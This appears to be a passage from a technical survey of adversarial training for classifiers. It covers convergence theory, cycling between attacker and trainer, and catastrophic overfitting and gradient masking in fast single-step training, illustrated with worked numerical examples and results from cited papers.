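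The remedy, called Danskin's Descent Direction, is to collect several strong attacks and mix their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the method looks for the weights, adding up to 1, that give the steepest descent. In the example, equal weights give the gradient (0, 1), so a step of 0.1 lowers v to 0.9 and the loss on both attacks to 1.9. The method can only mix attacks that the search has found, so if the attacker finds s = 1 but misses s = −1, it has only one gradient to use.

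Latorre and colleagues concede that ordinary PGD training still performs better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's signals using averages over the current batch. They add that current theory cannot explain this.

One possible reason is that later steps can make up for a step that raises the worst-case loss. In the example, the rise to 2.3 makes s = −1 the only best attack. The next step against it returns u to 0 and lowers v to 0.8, so the worst-case loss after two rounds is 1.8, the same as after two rounds of the mixed gradient. The Moreau envelope with λ = 1 falls in both rounds, from 1.5 to 1.42 and then to 1.3. The objection therefore refutes the claim that every step lowers the worst-case loss, but it does not invalidate convergence proofs that track the envelope.

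Exact ties are rare, because a worst-case loss that changes at a limited rate has a well-defined gradient at almost every parameter setting. But near-ties can cause trouble at ordinary step sizes. At u = 0.01 and v = 1, the only best attack is s = 1, and a step against it raises the worst-case loss if the step size η is above about 0.013.

### Training against a fixed attack program

Fiez and colleagues avoid the search for the best attack by minimising the loss under a fixed list of attack programs, which may use random starting points. For a single program that returns the attack A(θ) when it faces the model θ, this loss is g(θ) = ℓ(θ, A(θ)), and its gradient is

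$$\nabla g(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,A(\theta))+DA(\theta)\,\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,A(\theta))$$

where DA(θ) describes how the attack moves when the parameters change. Standard adversarial training keeps only the first term. The second is zero when the search has stopped at a flat peak, whether or not the peak is the highest one, but most searches stop earlier. Computing both terms at most doubles the cost of an update.

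The proof assumes that the loss stays between −B and B, its slope is at most G, its gradient changes at a rate of at most L and its curvature at a rate of at most ρ. The attack program must respond smoothly too. The attack may move by at most G′ when the parameters move by one unit, and the rate of this movement may change by at most L′. The expected squared slope of the Moreau envelope of g, at a model from a randomly chosen round, is then at most ε² after T rounds if

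$$T\ \ge\ \frac{16\,B\,\hat L\,\hat G^2}{\varepsilon^4},\qquad \hat L=L(1+G')^2+GL',\qquad \hat G=G(1+G')$$

If the attack programs use no randomness, a second algorithm needs only on the order of 1/ε³ gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither result requires concavity, and both algorithms make steady progress on g instead of cycling.

However, the constants can be very large. For an attacker that takes k gradient steps of size η, Fiez and colleagues bound G′ by (1 + ηL)^k and L′ by 4(ρ/L)(1 + ηL)^{2k}. If B, G, L and ρ are all 1, and η and ε are both 0.1, the bound is about 82 million rounds for a ten-step attack and 3.5 trillion for a 40-step attack. If the attacker's problem is concave, the 40-step bound is 600 million. More attack steps may reduce the attacker gap, but they make the guarantee on training time far weaker.

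Fiez and colleagues expect this exponential growth to be rare in practice. When they measured the gradient of g on MNIST at several stages of training, its size did not grow exponentially with the number of attack steps.

The smoothness assumption also excludes PGD, the most common attack. PGD pushes the attacked picture back into the allowed box after each step, and Fiez and colleagues show that this projection can violate the assumption. In the two-parameter example, a full search from s = −1 stays there while u is below 1 but ends at s = 1 as soon as u exceeds 1. Language-model attacks that choose among whole words have similar jumps.

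For their test on MNIST, they therefore used ten steps of gradient ascent without a box. They trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs and repeated the experiment five times. Training on attacks made the network much more robust than ordinary training did, and using both terms of the gradient worked better than using only the first. The networks also resisted attacks of similar computational power that used a different step size, number of steps or optimiser. The theorem does not predict this result, because it covers only the attack programs used in training.

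They also tried a toy version of a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to imitate data while an opponent learns to tell the imitation from the original. Ordinary gradient descent-ascent goes in cycles on this problem. When the opponent restarted every round and took ten steps, the imitating model moved steadily to the correct answer, and it got there faster with the second gradient term.

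This guarantee doesn't require concavity, but it covers only attacks on the list. The first two rounds in the table at the start show how much this can matter, with g falling from 1 to 0 while the worst-case loss rises from 3 to 3.6. The second gradient term also rewards any change to the model that misdirects the attack program's search.

### Conditions that hold only near the best attack

More recent work returns to the true worst-case loss and asks how little concavity the proofs need. Lu and Wang (2025), in *A first-order method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems under a local Kurdyka–Lojasiewicz condition*, assume that every attack close to the best one, but not as good, has a slope of at least

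$$C\cdot(\text{attacker gap})^{p}$$

for some constants C > 0 and p from 1/2 up to, but not including, 1. A Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition of this kind means that a search cannot come to rest in the region where it holds except at a best attack. Earlier papers imposed such conditions on all attacks, which would rule out low peaks altogether. Lu and Wang require it only when the attacker gap is at most γ‖∇φ(θ)‖^σ, so the region can shrink as the model approaches a stationary point.

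The method needs a nearly best attack on the initial model. In each later round, the attacker starts from its previous attack, and the model takes a step short enough to keep that attack inside the region. The attacker can then follow the highest peak without searching for it again. If σ is at most 1, the number of rounds grows like 1/ε² for p = 1/2 and 1/ε⁴ for p = 3/4, ignoring logarithms. The number of gradient evaluations also grows like 1/ε² for p = 1/2, but it grows like 1/ε¹⁰ for p = 3/4, where halving ε can take 1,024 times as many evaluations. *A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (2025) proves the same growth in rounds for attackers with more complicated constraints than a box.

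The condition excludes the ties that Latorre and colleagues describe. Lu and Wang prove that, under it, all best attacks give the same gradient wherever the worst-case loss is not stationary. In the two-parameter example, the low peak at s = −1 has an attacker gap of 4u when u is between 0 and 1. As u approaches zero, this gap vanishes but the slope of the worst-case loss stays above 2, so the region where the condition must hold eventually includes the low peak. The condition fails there because the attacker's slope is zero.

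Neither paper tests the condition on a neural network. The experiments use random synthetic problems with up to 300 variables per player, chosen so that the attacker's problem splits into small separate searches. This let Lu and Wang compare their final attacks with a global search. In the first paper, the attacks fell short of the global search by 0.25 to 0.84 on average, on problems where the method had lowered the objective by hundreds. Lu and Wang set most of the constants by trial because the true values were unknown.

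Lu and Wang note that a broad class of functions satisfies some local condition of this type for each fixed model. It is harder to find one set of constants that works for every model that training may reach. Confirming that proposed constants work on a large network would require knowing the best attack, but a single counterexample would refute them. The many local maxima with nearly equal loss that Mądry and colleagues found give reason for caution, because each has zero slope and may be only slightly worse than the best attack.

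The training set makes this worse because the condition applies to the attacks on all examples together. Suppose the attacker has found the best attack on all but one of 50,000 pictures, and on that one it is stuck at a local peak where the loss is 0.5 below the maximum. The average loss is then only 0.00001 below its maximum, but the slope is zero. The condition can therefore hold only in a region that excludes this point, and the model's steps must be small enough to keep the attacker gap below 0.00001.

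## Models simple enough to follow from first round to last

For a few simple models, researchers can bound the worst-case loss or error, rather than just the slope of the loss, which may be small even when the model is bad. The simplest is a linear classifier, which answers "yes" if a weighted sum of the input's coordinates is positive and "no" otherwise. An attacker cannot get stuck in a local maximum with this model. If it may move an input by a distance of at most r, the best attack moves it the full distance straight towards the boundary between the two answers, crossing it if possible.

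### Linear classifiers on separable data

The margin of a classifier that gets every training example right is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. If the margin is greater than r, every attack on the training examples fails. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) assume a perfect attacker and a training set on which some linear classifier has a margin γ larger than r. They begin with a version of the Perceptron, an early learning rule that changes the weights only after a mistake. When an attack succeeds, the program adds the attacked input to the weights if the right answer is "yes" and subtracts it if the right answer is "no".

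The best classifier still has a margin of at least γ − r on attacked inputs, so each update moves the weights by at least γ − r in its direction. After T updates, the weights have a length of at least T(γ − r). If no input is longer than 1, each update also adds at most (1 + r)² to the squared length, so the length is at most √T(1 + r). Both statements can hold only if

$$T\le\left(\frac{1+r}{\gamma-r}\right)^2$$

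With γ = 0.5 and r = 0.4, at most 196 attacks can succeed, after which the margin is at least 0.4. With r = 0.49, the limit rises to 22,201. As with halving, the limit on successes also holds for weak attackers, but the margin is not guaranteed when the attacker is weak.

For gradient descent on the logistic loss with a constant step size η, Charles and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss after t rounds is at most

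$$\frac1t+\frac{1}{\eta(t-1)}\left(\frac14+\frac{(\ln t)^2}{(\gamma-r)^2}\right)$$

With the same γ and r and the largest step the theorem allows, the bound is 0.19 after a million rounds and 0.026 after ten million. If an attack succeeds on even one of 100 training examples, the average loss is at least (ln 2)/100, or 0.0069. The bound takes about 45 million rounds to fall below that and rule out any successful attack, so it is far looser than the Perceptron's.

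Ordinary training on unattacked examples can take many more rounds to reach the same margin. Suppose the only training example is the point (1, 0), labeled "yes", and training starts from the weights (0, 10) with a step size of 1. The best classifier ignores the second coordinate and has a margin of 1. In ordinary training, the second weight stays at 10 because the example's second coordinate is zero, so the first weight must reach 20.6 for a margin of 0.9. The gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident, so after t rounds the first weight has grown only to about ln t, and reaching 20.6 takes about 930 million rounds. An attacker with r = 0.9 makes the example's second coordinate negative, and training on the attacked example reduces the second weight. After 13 rounds, the weights are about (5.7, 2.6) and the margin is 0.91.

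Charles and colleagues use this kind of example to show that ordinary training can take exponentially long. Their stated lower bound of e^100 rounds for these numbers is too high, since 930 million is about e^20.6, but the growth is still exponential. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) proves that ordinary gradient descent also approaches a robust margin slowly in a network with two ReLU units, and progress in its experiments is often even slower than the theorem's rate. The paper argues that larger networks probably have the same problem because they can contain such small networks, but it does not prove this.

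Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, compare how quickly the two kinds of training find the direction with the largest margin. In both, the part of the weights that points elsewhere stays bounded, so the error in direction shrinks as the weights grow longer. Under ordinary training, their length grows like ln T after T rounds. Attacks reduce the margin that training sees to γ − r, so the loss fades more slowly and the length grows at least like ln(T)/(γ − r). If the developer sets r so close to γ that the difference shrinks roughly like 1/√T, the length grows roughly like √T. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the rates are:

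| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, r tuned to γ |
|---|---|---|
| Error in direction after T rounds | 1/ln T | 1/√T |
| Rounds for an error of ε | e^(1/ε) | 1/ε² |
| Loss on unattacked examples after T rounds | 1/T | e^(−μ√T/ln T), for some μ > 0 |

For ε = 0.05, the expressions in the middle row are about 485 million and 400. But the omitted constants can be large, and the developer must know both γ and the number of rounds in advance to tune r. For attackers limited to a box, as with images, Li and colleagues prove only the 1/ln T rate.

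Even then, the worst-case loss falls quickly, because a model can resist attacks of size r without having the best possible direction. In experiments on the Iris flower measurements, Charles and colleagues saw the margin rise quickly to r and then much more slowly.

### Refitting until every stored attack fails

Charles and colleagues also study a developer who stores all attacks and, in each round, picks any linear classifier that gets the original examples and all stored attacks right. This looks more thorough than one gradient step, but it can be exponentially slower. Their training set has just two examples, at opposite points in a space with d dimensions. For any target margin ε up to r, an unlucky choice of classifiers can keep the margin at or below ε for

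$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2}{(\gamma+\varepsilon)^2}\right)$$

rounds, where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify.

A classifier with a small margin has a boundary tilted close to the examples. An attack on it rules out classifiers with a similar tilt, but a high-dimensional space has exponentially many tilts that are different enough to remain. The developer can end up trying them one by one, like the developer who went through 1,023 flawed candidates. A gradient step avoids this because every successful attack pushes the weights towards the best classifier. A developer who refitted by choosing the largest margin on the stored data would also avoid the unlucky choices in this proof.

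### Two layers and a searching attacker

Mianjy and Arora replace the linear classifier with a network that has one hidden layer of any width. Its leaky ReLU units pass positive signals unchanged and multiply negative ones by a number a between 0 and 1. The attacker no longer has a closed formula, so it must search by PGD, using the mirrored loss described earlier. The data must still be linearly separable with a margin γ larger than r, and Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that a linear classifier would be enough for such data.

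They bound the quality of the attack with the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. If an input has an attack that is strong enough, this probability under the best attack is at most twice its value under the attack found, plus an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of attack steps. The proof can therefore move from the attacked loss to the worst-case error. For inputs of length at most R and initial weights close to zero, some model in the run fails on at most a share 2ε of new examples, on average over the random training data, within about

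$$\frac{64\,(R+r)^2}{(\gamma-r)^2\,a^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. With R = 1, γ = 0.5, r = 0.4 and a = 0.5, getting the failure rate to 10% takes up to 20 million rounds, each on one fresh example. Each search needs about 26 steps multiplied by the squared length of the hidden layer's weights, which may grow during training. In the worst case, halving ε multiplies the total number of attack steps by 32.

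The failure rate in this theorem leaves out attacks that only just succeed, because an attack counts only if it pushes the score for the right answer below −β. With the numbers above and the hidden layer's weights scaled to length 1, β is at least 0.4, while no score can exceed 1.4 in absolute value. Mianjy and Arora give another version of the theorem that allows any β above zero by shrinking the output layer's weights. But this shrinks all scores in the same proportion, so the same attacks go uncounted. If a = 1, the network is linear and β can be zero, so the theorem covers every attack.

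### Very wide networks

For data that no straight boundary can separate, several proofs use a different argument based on very wide networks. With enough units per layer, each weight barely moves from its random starting value during training, and the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The loss on a fixed set of attacked inputs is then nearly convex in the weights, so gradient descent has a regret bound similar to the one for multiplicative weights.

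Let θ\* be any set of weights close to the starting point, and φ(θ\*) its worst-case loss on the training set. The attacks found in training cannot cost θ\* more than this, so an average regret of at most ε gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{attacked loss of }\theta_t\ \le\ \varphi(\theta^*)+\varepsilon$$

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) apply this argument to deep networks and any attacker. Their proof does not require the attack to vary continuously with the weights, whereas the convergence proof in *Feature Purification* (2020) assumes a form of continuity that limits how fast the attack can change. The number of rounds grows like 1/ε² and the required width like 1/ε⁷, so halving ε takes four times as many rounds and a network 128 times as wide.

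The left side of the bound is only the attacked loss, so the bound doesn't include the attacker gap. Gao and colleagues allow an attacker that returns every input unchanged, and for that attacker the theorem guarantees only a low loss on clean examples. The bound is also useful only if some θ\* near the starting point has a low worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues prove that such a θ\* exists for suitable two-layer networks, but the width and number of rounds they need are exponential in the number of input coordinates.

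Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, remove this exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks if the training examples are far enough apart. With n examples scaled to length 1, each at least a distance D from the others, the required width and number of rounds are polynomial in the quantity

$$(n/\varepsilon)^{1/s},\qquad s=D\,(D-2r)$$

The width also depends polynomially on the number of input coordinates. For random points in a high-dimensional space, D is about 1.22, so with r = 0.05, n = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, the quantity is about 14,000. It rises to about 10^95 if the two closest examples are only 0.3 apart. Zhang and colleagues measured distances between CIFAR10 images and found that very few were close together. They suggest leaving those out of training and counting them as failures. Their theorem, too, bounds only the attacked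 loss.

With a perfect attacker, the same approach can cover new examples and the true worst case. Li and Telgarsky prove in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) that a wide two-layer network with suitable settings can get arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case loss that any function could achieve. The result holds even if the data are not separable and some labels are wrong. Even the best function may have a high worst-case loss on such data, so they compare the trained network with another network instead of aiming for zero loss.

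A model with nearly the lowest possible worst-case loss can still fail often under attack. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, one "yes" and one "no", and the attacker can turn either into the other. A model that gives every input a score of 0 has the lowest worst-case logistic loss, ln 2. A model with scores of 0.001 and −0.001 has almost the same loss, but the attacker can make it fail every time, while a model that always answers "yes" fails only half the time. Li and Telgarsky fix this by adjusting the score at which the answer changes from "no" to "yes". With the best cut-off, the worst-case failure rate exceeds its lowest possible value by at most 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 adds at most about 12 percentage points of failures, and 0.0001 adds at most about 1.2.

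The proof requires training to stop while the weights are still near their starting values. Li and Telgarsky note that real networks soon pass this stage, and that error under attack then rises quickly on new examples while it keeps falling on the training set.

Recent theory extends some of these results to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns a new classification task from examples in its prompt. Under the paper's assumptions, adversarial training approaches the lowest worst-case error that any classifier could achieve across tasks, while ordinary training cannot reach it. The paper analyses the model that minimises the training loss and does not count the rounds needed to reach it.

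### A perfect attacker and a perfect trainer that never settle

Adversarial training can fail to converge even for linear classifiers if each round fully retrains the model against only the latest attacks. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* for attackers who can shift each input feature by up to a fixed amount.

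Take a single feature that equals 1 for every "yes" example and −1 for every "no" example, with a budget of 2. The model multiplies the feature by one weight and answers "yes" if the result is positive. Its loss is the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the score for the right answer, or zero if that is negative. If the weight starts out positive, the attack moves the "yes" examples from 1 to −1 and the "no" examples from −1 to 1. Retraining then makes the weight negative. The next attack starts again from the original data and pushes the other way, so the "yes" examples move from 1 to 3 and retraining makes the weight positive again. If training picks the smallest weight with zero loss on the latest attacks, the rounds continue like this forever:

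| Round | "Yes" examples after the attack | Weight after retraining | Loss on these attacks | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.33 |

After every retraining, the model gets all the latest attacks right, but the next attack fools it on every example. This happens even though the attacker and the model both respond perfectly each time, because retraining moves the weight a long way while holding the attack fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the attack fixed only for small moves.

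A developer can avoid the cycle by minimising the worst-case loss directly, because this accounts for the attacker's reply to every weight. For a weight w, the worst-case loss here is 1 − w + 2|w|, which has its minimum of 1 at w = 0. A small gradient step against the latest attack also moves the weight towards zero from either side. A developer who kept all the old attacks, as in fictitious play, and retrained on them with a slight penalty on large weights would reach w = 0 after the fourth attack.

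In a test on MNIST, Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell zeros from ones, with five gradient steps after each attack. After ten rounds, direct minimisation reached about 80% accuracy under attack, and alternating training about 20%. With one gradient step per round, the two methods performed similarly, as Danskin's theorem would suggest. Adding a second step cut alternating training's accuracy under attack by about 10 points.

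Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the attacker's budget is at least as large as the feature's average size. In alternating training, a positive weight on such a feature becomes zero or negative in the next round, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. Under further conditions, including many such features and a strong penalty on large weights, the weights do not settle at zero and training never converges.

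They also prove that the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, unlike the game with two models and two attacks. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker shifts the average of each non-robust feature exactly to zero, so the classifier learns nothing from that feature when it is retrained. In the example, the attacker would move the "yes" examples from 1 to 0, using only half the budget. The attacker loses nothing by doing this, because all attacks on a feature with zero weight do equally well.

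In the one-feature example, the equilibrium classifier gives every input a score of zero, so it cannot separate "yes" from "no". Balcan and colleagues also built an artificial data set with one robust feature that is right 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features that the attacker can reverse. Alternating training produced 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under attack, while direct minimisation produced 70% on both.

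## Attackers that fail because of the training itself

The convergence theorems for gradient training assume that the attacker comes within a tolerance δ of the best attack on every model that training produces, and δ limits how small a slope they can guarantee. A developer can choose the attack program, but how close it comes to the best attack also depends on the model, which changes in every round. Training can therefore lower the loss under attack just by making the model harder for that program to search.

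For example, if the attacked loss falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the attacker gap grows from 0.1 to 0.7, the worst-case loss stays at 0.9.

A model with two parameters, b and c, can produce these numbers. The attacker picks a shift s between 0 and 1, and the loss is bs + 4cs(1 − s). The second term is a hump that is zero at both ends of the range. A single-step attacker computes the slope at s = 0 and, because it is positive, moves straight to s = 1, where the loss is b.

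| | b | c | Attacked loss | Worst-case loss | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| After training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Each update at s = 1 lowers b but has no effect on c, because the hump has no height there. Noise in the updates can raise c, and later rounds don't lower it. The gap can therefore grow even if no update rewards a larger gap. In the second row, a single extra trial at s = 0.5 would reveal a loss of 0.9.

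### Single-step attacks on ImageNet

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, describe this problem for attacks that compute one gradient at the original picture and then move every pixel by the full amount allowed. The best-known is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The paper points out that a flexible enough network can minimise its loss under such an attack either by being robust to every allowed change or by having a loss that curves so sharply near each picture that the gradient there leads the attacker to a harmless input.

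They tested an Inception v3 network that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack. The table compares its error rates with those of the same kind of network after ordinary training:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

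Under the attack used in training, the adversarially trained network made only slightly more mistakes than on clean pictures. But adding a random step before the gradient step raised its error rate to 64.8%, even though the total change to each pixel stayed within the same limit. This worked better than two gradient steps, although the reverse was true on the ordinary network. For the adversarially trained network, then, a random direction was a better first step than the gradient at the original picture.

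The attack had also become weaker. When Tramèr and colleagues computed attacks on the adversarially trained network and used them against the ordinary Inception v3, the error rate was 36.4%, compared with 43.8% for attacks computed on another ordinary network, Inception v4. If training had only taught the network to resist strong attacks, attacks computed on it should still have worked well on an ordinary network.

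### Defences that hide their gradients

Designers can also build the same weakness into a defence. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without proof, that their defences resisted an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or too noisy to guide a search. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

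Some of these defences cleaned up each picture with a step that has no useful derivative. The researchers ran that step as usual, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy under attack fell to 55% for one of the seven defences and to between 0% and 9% for the other six, leaving out the adversarial training that some of those six added.

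Athalye and colleagues distinguish networks with an added component that hides gradients from networks where training itself makes the attack's search fail, such as the one trained on ImageNet. Adding such a component can lower the loss under attack before the model has trained on any failures.

The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, kept 47% accuracy under the new tests. This is evidence that training against a multi-step attacker can produce real robustness, but the tests covered only the finished network, not versions from earlier in training.

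### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training remained attractive because it takes much less computation than PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it could produce a robust CIFAR10 network in about 12 minutes if each attack started from a random point in the allowed box. They also found that small changes to the attack could make robustness suddenly vanish during training, which they called catastrophic overfitting. The networks in the table trained with a pixel limit of 8, and the last column gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts:

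| Starting point | Step size | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Original picture, training stopped early | 8 | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random point | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Random point, training stopped early | 16 | 70.9% | 40.4% |

The two-parameter example suggests why the step of 16 failed. The allowed range for each colour value is 16 wide, so a step of 16 ends at an edge of the range wherever it starts. In the example, a full-width step always lands at s = 0 or s = 1 and misses the hump. A step half as wide usually lands between those points, and training on the resulting inputs would lower c.

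Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured one collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training on CIFAR10, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the attacked loss fell from 0.565 to 0.133. The worst-case loss was at least 0.599 before the collapse and 1 after it, so the attacker gap grew to 0.867.

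Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. A developer who compared the two attacks a few epochs earlier would have concluded that the single-step attacker was good enough. Even if the gap is small on the current model, it can still grow after later updates.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a single-step attack other than FGSM and defines it as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training data.

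### Competing explanations

Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse happens because the attacks lack variety. FGSM changes every colour value by the full limit in one direction or the other, so the network never trains on smaller changes. After a collapse, the successful PGD attacks did tend to use more of these smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing ten-step PGD to use only full-size changes during training. The networks reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, about the same as the 50.5% from ordinary PGD training. Full-size changes are therefore not enough to cause a collapse if the attacker chooses their directions with an iterative search. The two-parameter example is too simple to show this because its range has only two ends, while a CIFAR10 picture has 2^3072 combinations of full-size changes.

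They trace the failure to curvature instead. FGSM finds the best attack if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed box. To measure how nearly this holds, they take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point in the box. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

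Even a network with a single layer of four filters collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small amounts of noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters'. Setting this filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, also address the lack of variety, but focus on the size of the attack. They attacked a collapsed network, which had been trained with changes of 8, using FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at a step of 6 and dropped sharply at a step of 2. This resembles the hump in the two-parameter example, where the loss is low at both ends of the range and high in the middle. Their method varies the step size and adjusts it to the curvature of the loss. They report that it consistently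 prevented collapse with the same settings for all the data sets and networks they tested.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular answer. The attack program uses the right label to compute its gradient, so its change to the picture can carry information about that label. The researchers found patterns in these changes that were shared by all pictures of a class. A network that uses these patterns to identify the label does well under the training attack without becoming robust. In one run with a limit of 16, the final network got 76.6% of pictures right under FGSM and none under PGD. Further training on clean pictures restored some robustness, but the collapse soon returned.

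*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. The loss could be an effect of the collapse rather than its cause, since the evidence comes from comparing networks before and after the collapse.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) asks why training does not undo the damage. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a moving average of the weights. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout.

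Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but robustness fell by 69 to 77%. Nothing in the training loss pushed the weights back, just as nothing pushed c back down in the two-parameter example. On this evidence, the weights can drift into the fragile region without a lower loss drawing them there, although accuracy under FGSM rose in this run too.

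These explanations overlap, and none has led to a theorem that predicts when a collapse will happen. In all of them, the attacker's weakness depends on how training has changed the network, so analyzing the attack program alone cannot bound the gap.

### Stronger attacks during training

More attack steps make it harder for the gap to grow without affecting the training loss. Ten-step PGD avoided the collapse in the experiments above, but attacks with only a few steps have not always avoided it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step training also collapsed when they raised the pixel limit. Pan tested a collapsing network with a three-step attack of step size 2. The network's accuracy under this attack rose to 86% as its robustness to the ten-step attack disappeared.

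For small networks, an exact search can measure how often PGD misses an attack that works. Wong and colleagues trained one MNIST network with PGD and another with single-step attacks from random starts, then computed the share of digits that no attack of size 0.1 could make each network misclassify. The share was 96.7% for the PGD-trained network, compared with 97.7% accuracy under a PGD attack, and 96.8% for the other network, compared with 97.5%. PGD therefore missed working attacks on only about 1% of digits. But the exact search took too long at 0.3, the limit used in training, and they ran it only on the finished networks.

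Stronger attacks can thus approximately restore the premise on the networks researchers have checked, but no theorem shows that a fixed number of steps keeps the gap below δ on every network training might reach.

Some remedies change the model so that a weak attack works better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add a penalty for gradients that point in different directions within the allowed box. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse even with a pixel limit of 32 or after 200 epochs, but it took about three times as long as without it. The penalty targets the cause of the attacker's failure, but it compares gradients only at sampled points and does not prove that the gap is small elsewhere in the box.

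Tramèr and colleagues instead take some of the attacks from other networks with fixed weights. Training cannot weaken these attacks, because they do not depend on the model being trained. With this method, Inception v3's highest error rate under attacks from a separate group of networks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. An attacker who used the network's own gradients after a random step did about as well as before. The method restores the premise for a fixed collection of attacks, but not for the best attack on the current model.

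### Random starts

A random start makes a collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the CIFAR10 experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, it raised the highest pixel limit at which single-step training worked from 6 to 9. At a limit of 10, accuracy under attack was again 0%.

Most of the benefit came from smaller changes to the picture rather than from randomness. A random start followed by a step of 10, cut off at the limit of 8, changes a picture about as much, on average, as a plain step of 7. Training with a plain step of 7 and stopping early gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a plain step of 8. A smaller change stays closer to the region where the gradient is accurate, but leaves larger attacks out of training.

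Random starts can also fail at small scale. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their randomised single-step attack until it classified over 90% of attacked digits correctly, but it classified only 18.0% correctly under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues later repeated this training with ten random seeds and averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Starting from anywhere in the allowed perturbation range and taking a full-size step raised the average to 86.2% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

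### Fresh attackers and early warnings

Testing the finished model with an attacker that played no part in training can reveal that the premise has failed, but it does not restore the premise, because the training loop stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues describe a 2017 competition in which the winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy against other teams' attacks, but some of those attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

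A developer can also run such tests during training and act on the results. Wong and colleagues used a five-step PGD attack on one batch of pictures to decide when to stop training. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) runs a check every 20 batches and switches to PGD training for the next 20 if the check shows a collapse. This keeps most rounds short, but the check detects the attacker's failure only after it has happened.

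Teymourian and colleagues try to give an earlier warning by comparing the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the attacked picture. Training can compute both with almost no extra computation. In one run, the two gradients began to point in different directions at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. In the second row of the two-parameter example, the slope changes from 3.4 at s = 0 to −3.0 at s = 1, a sign that the attacker has jumped over a peak.

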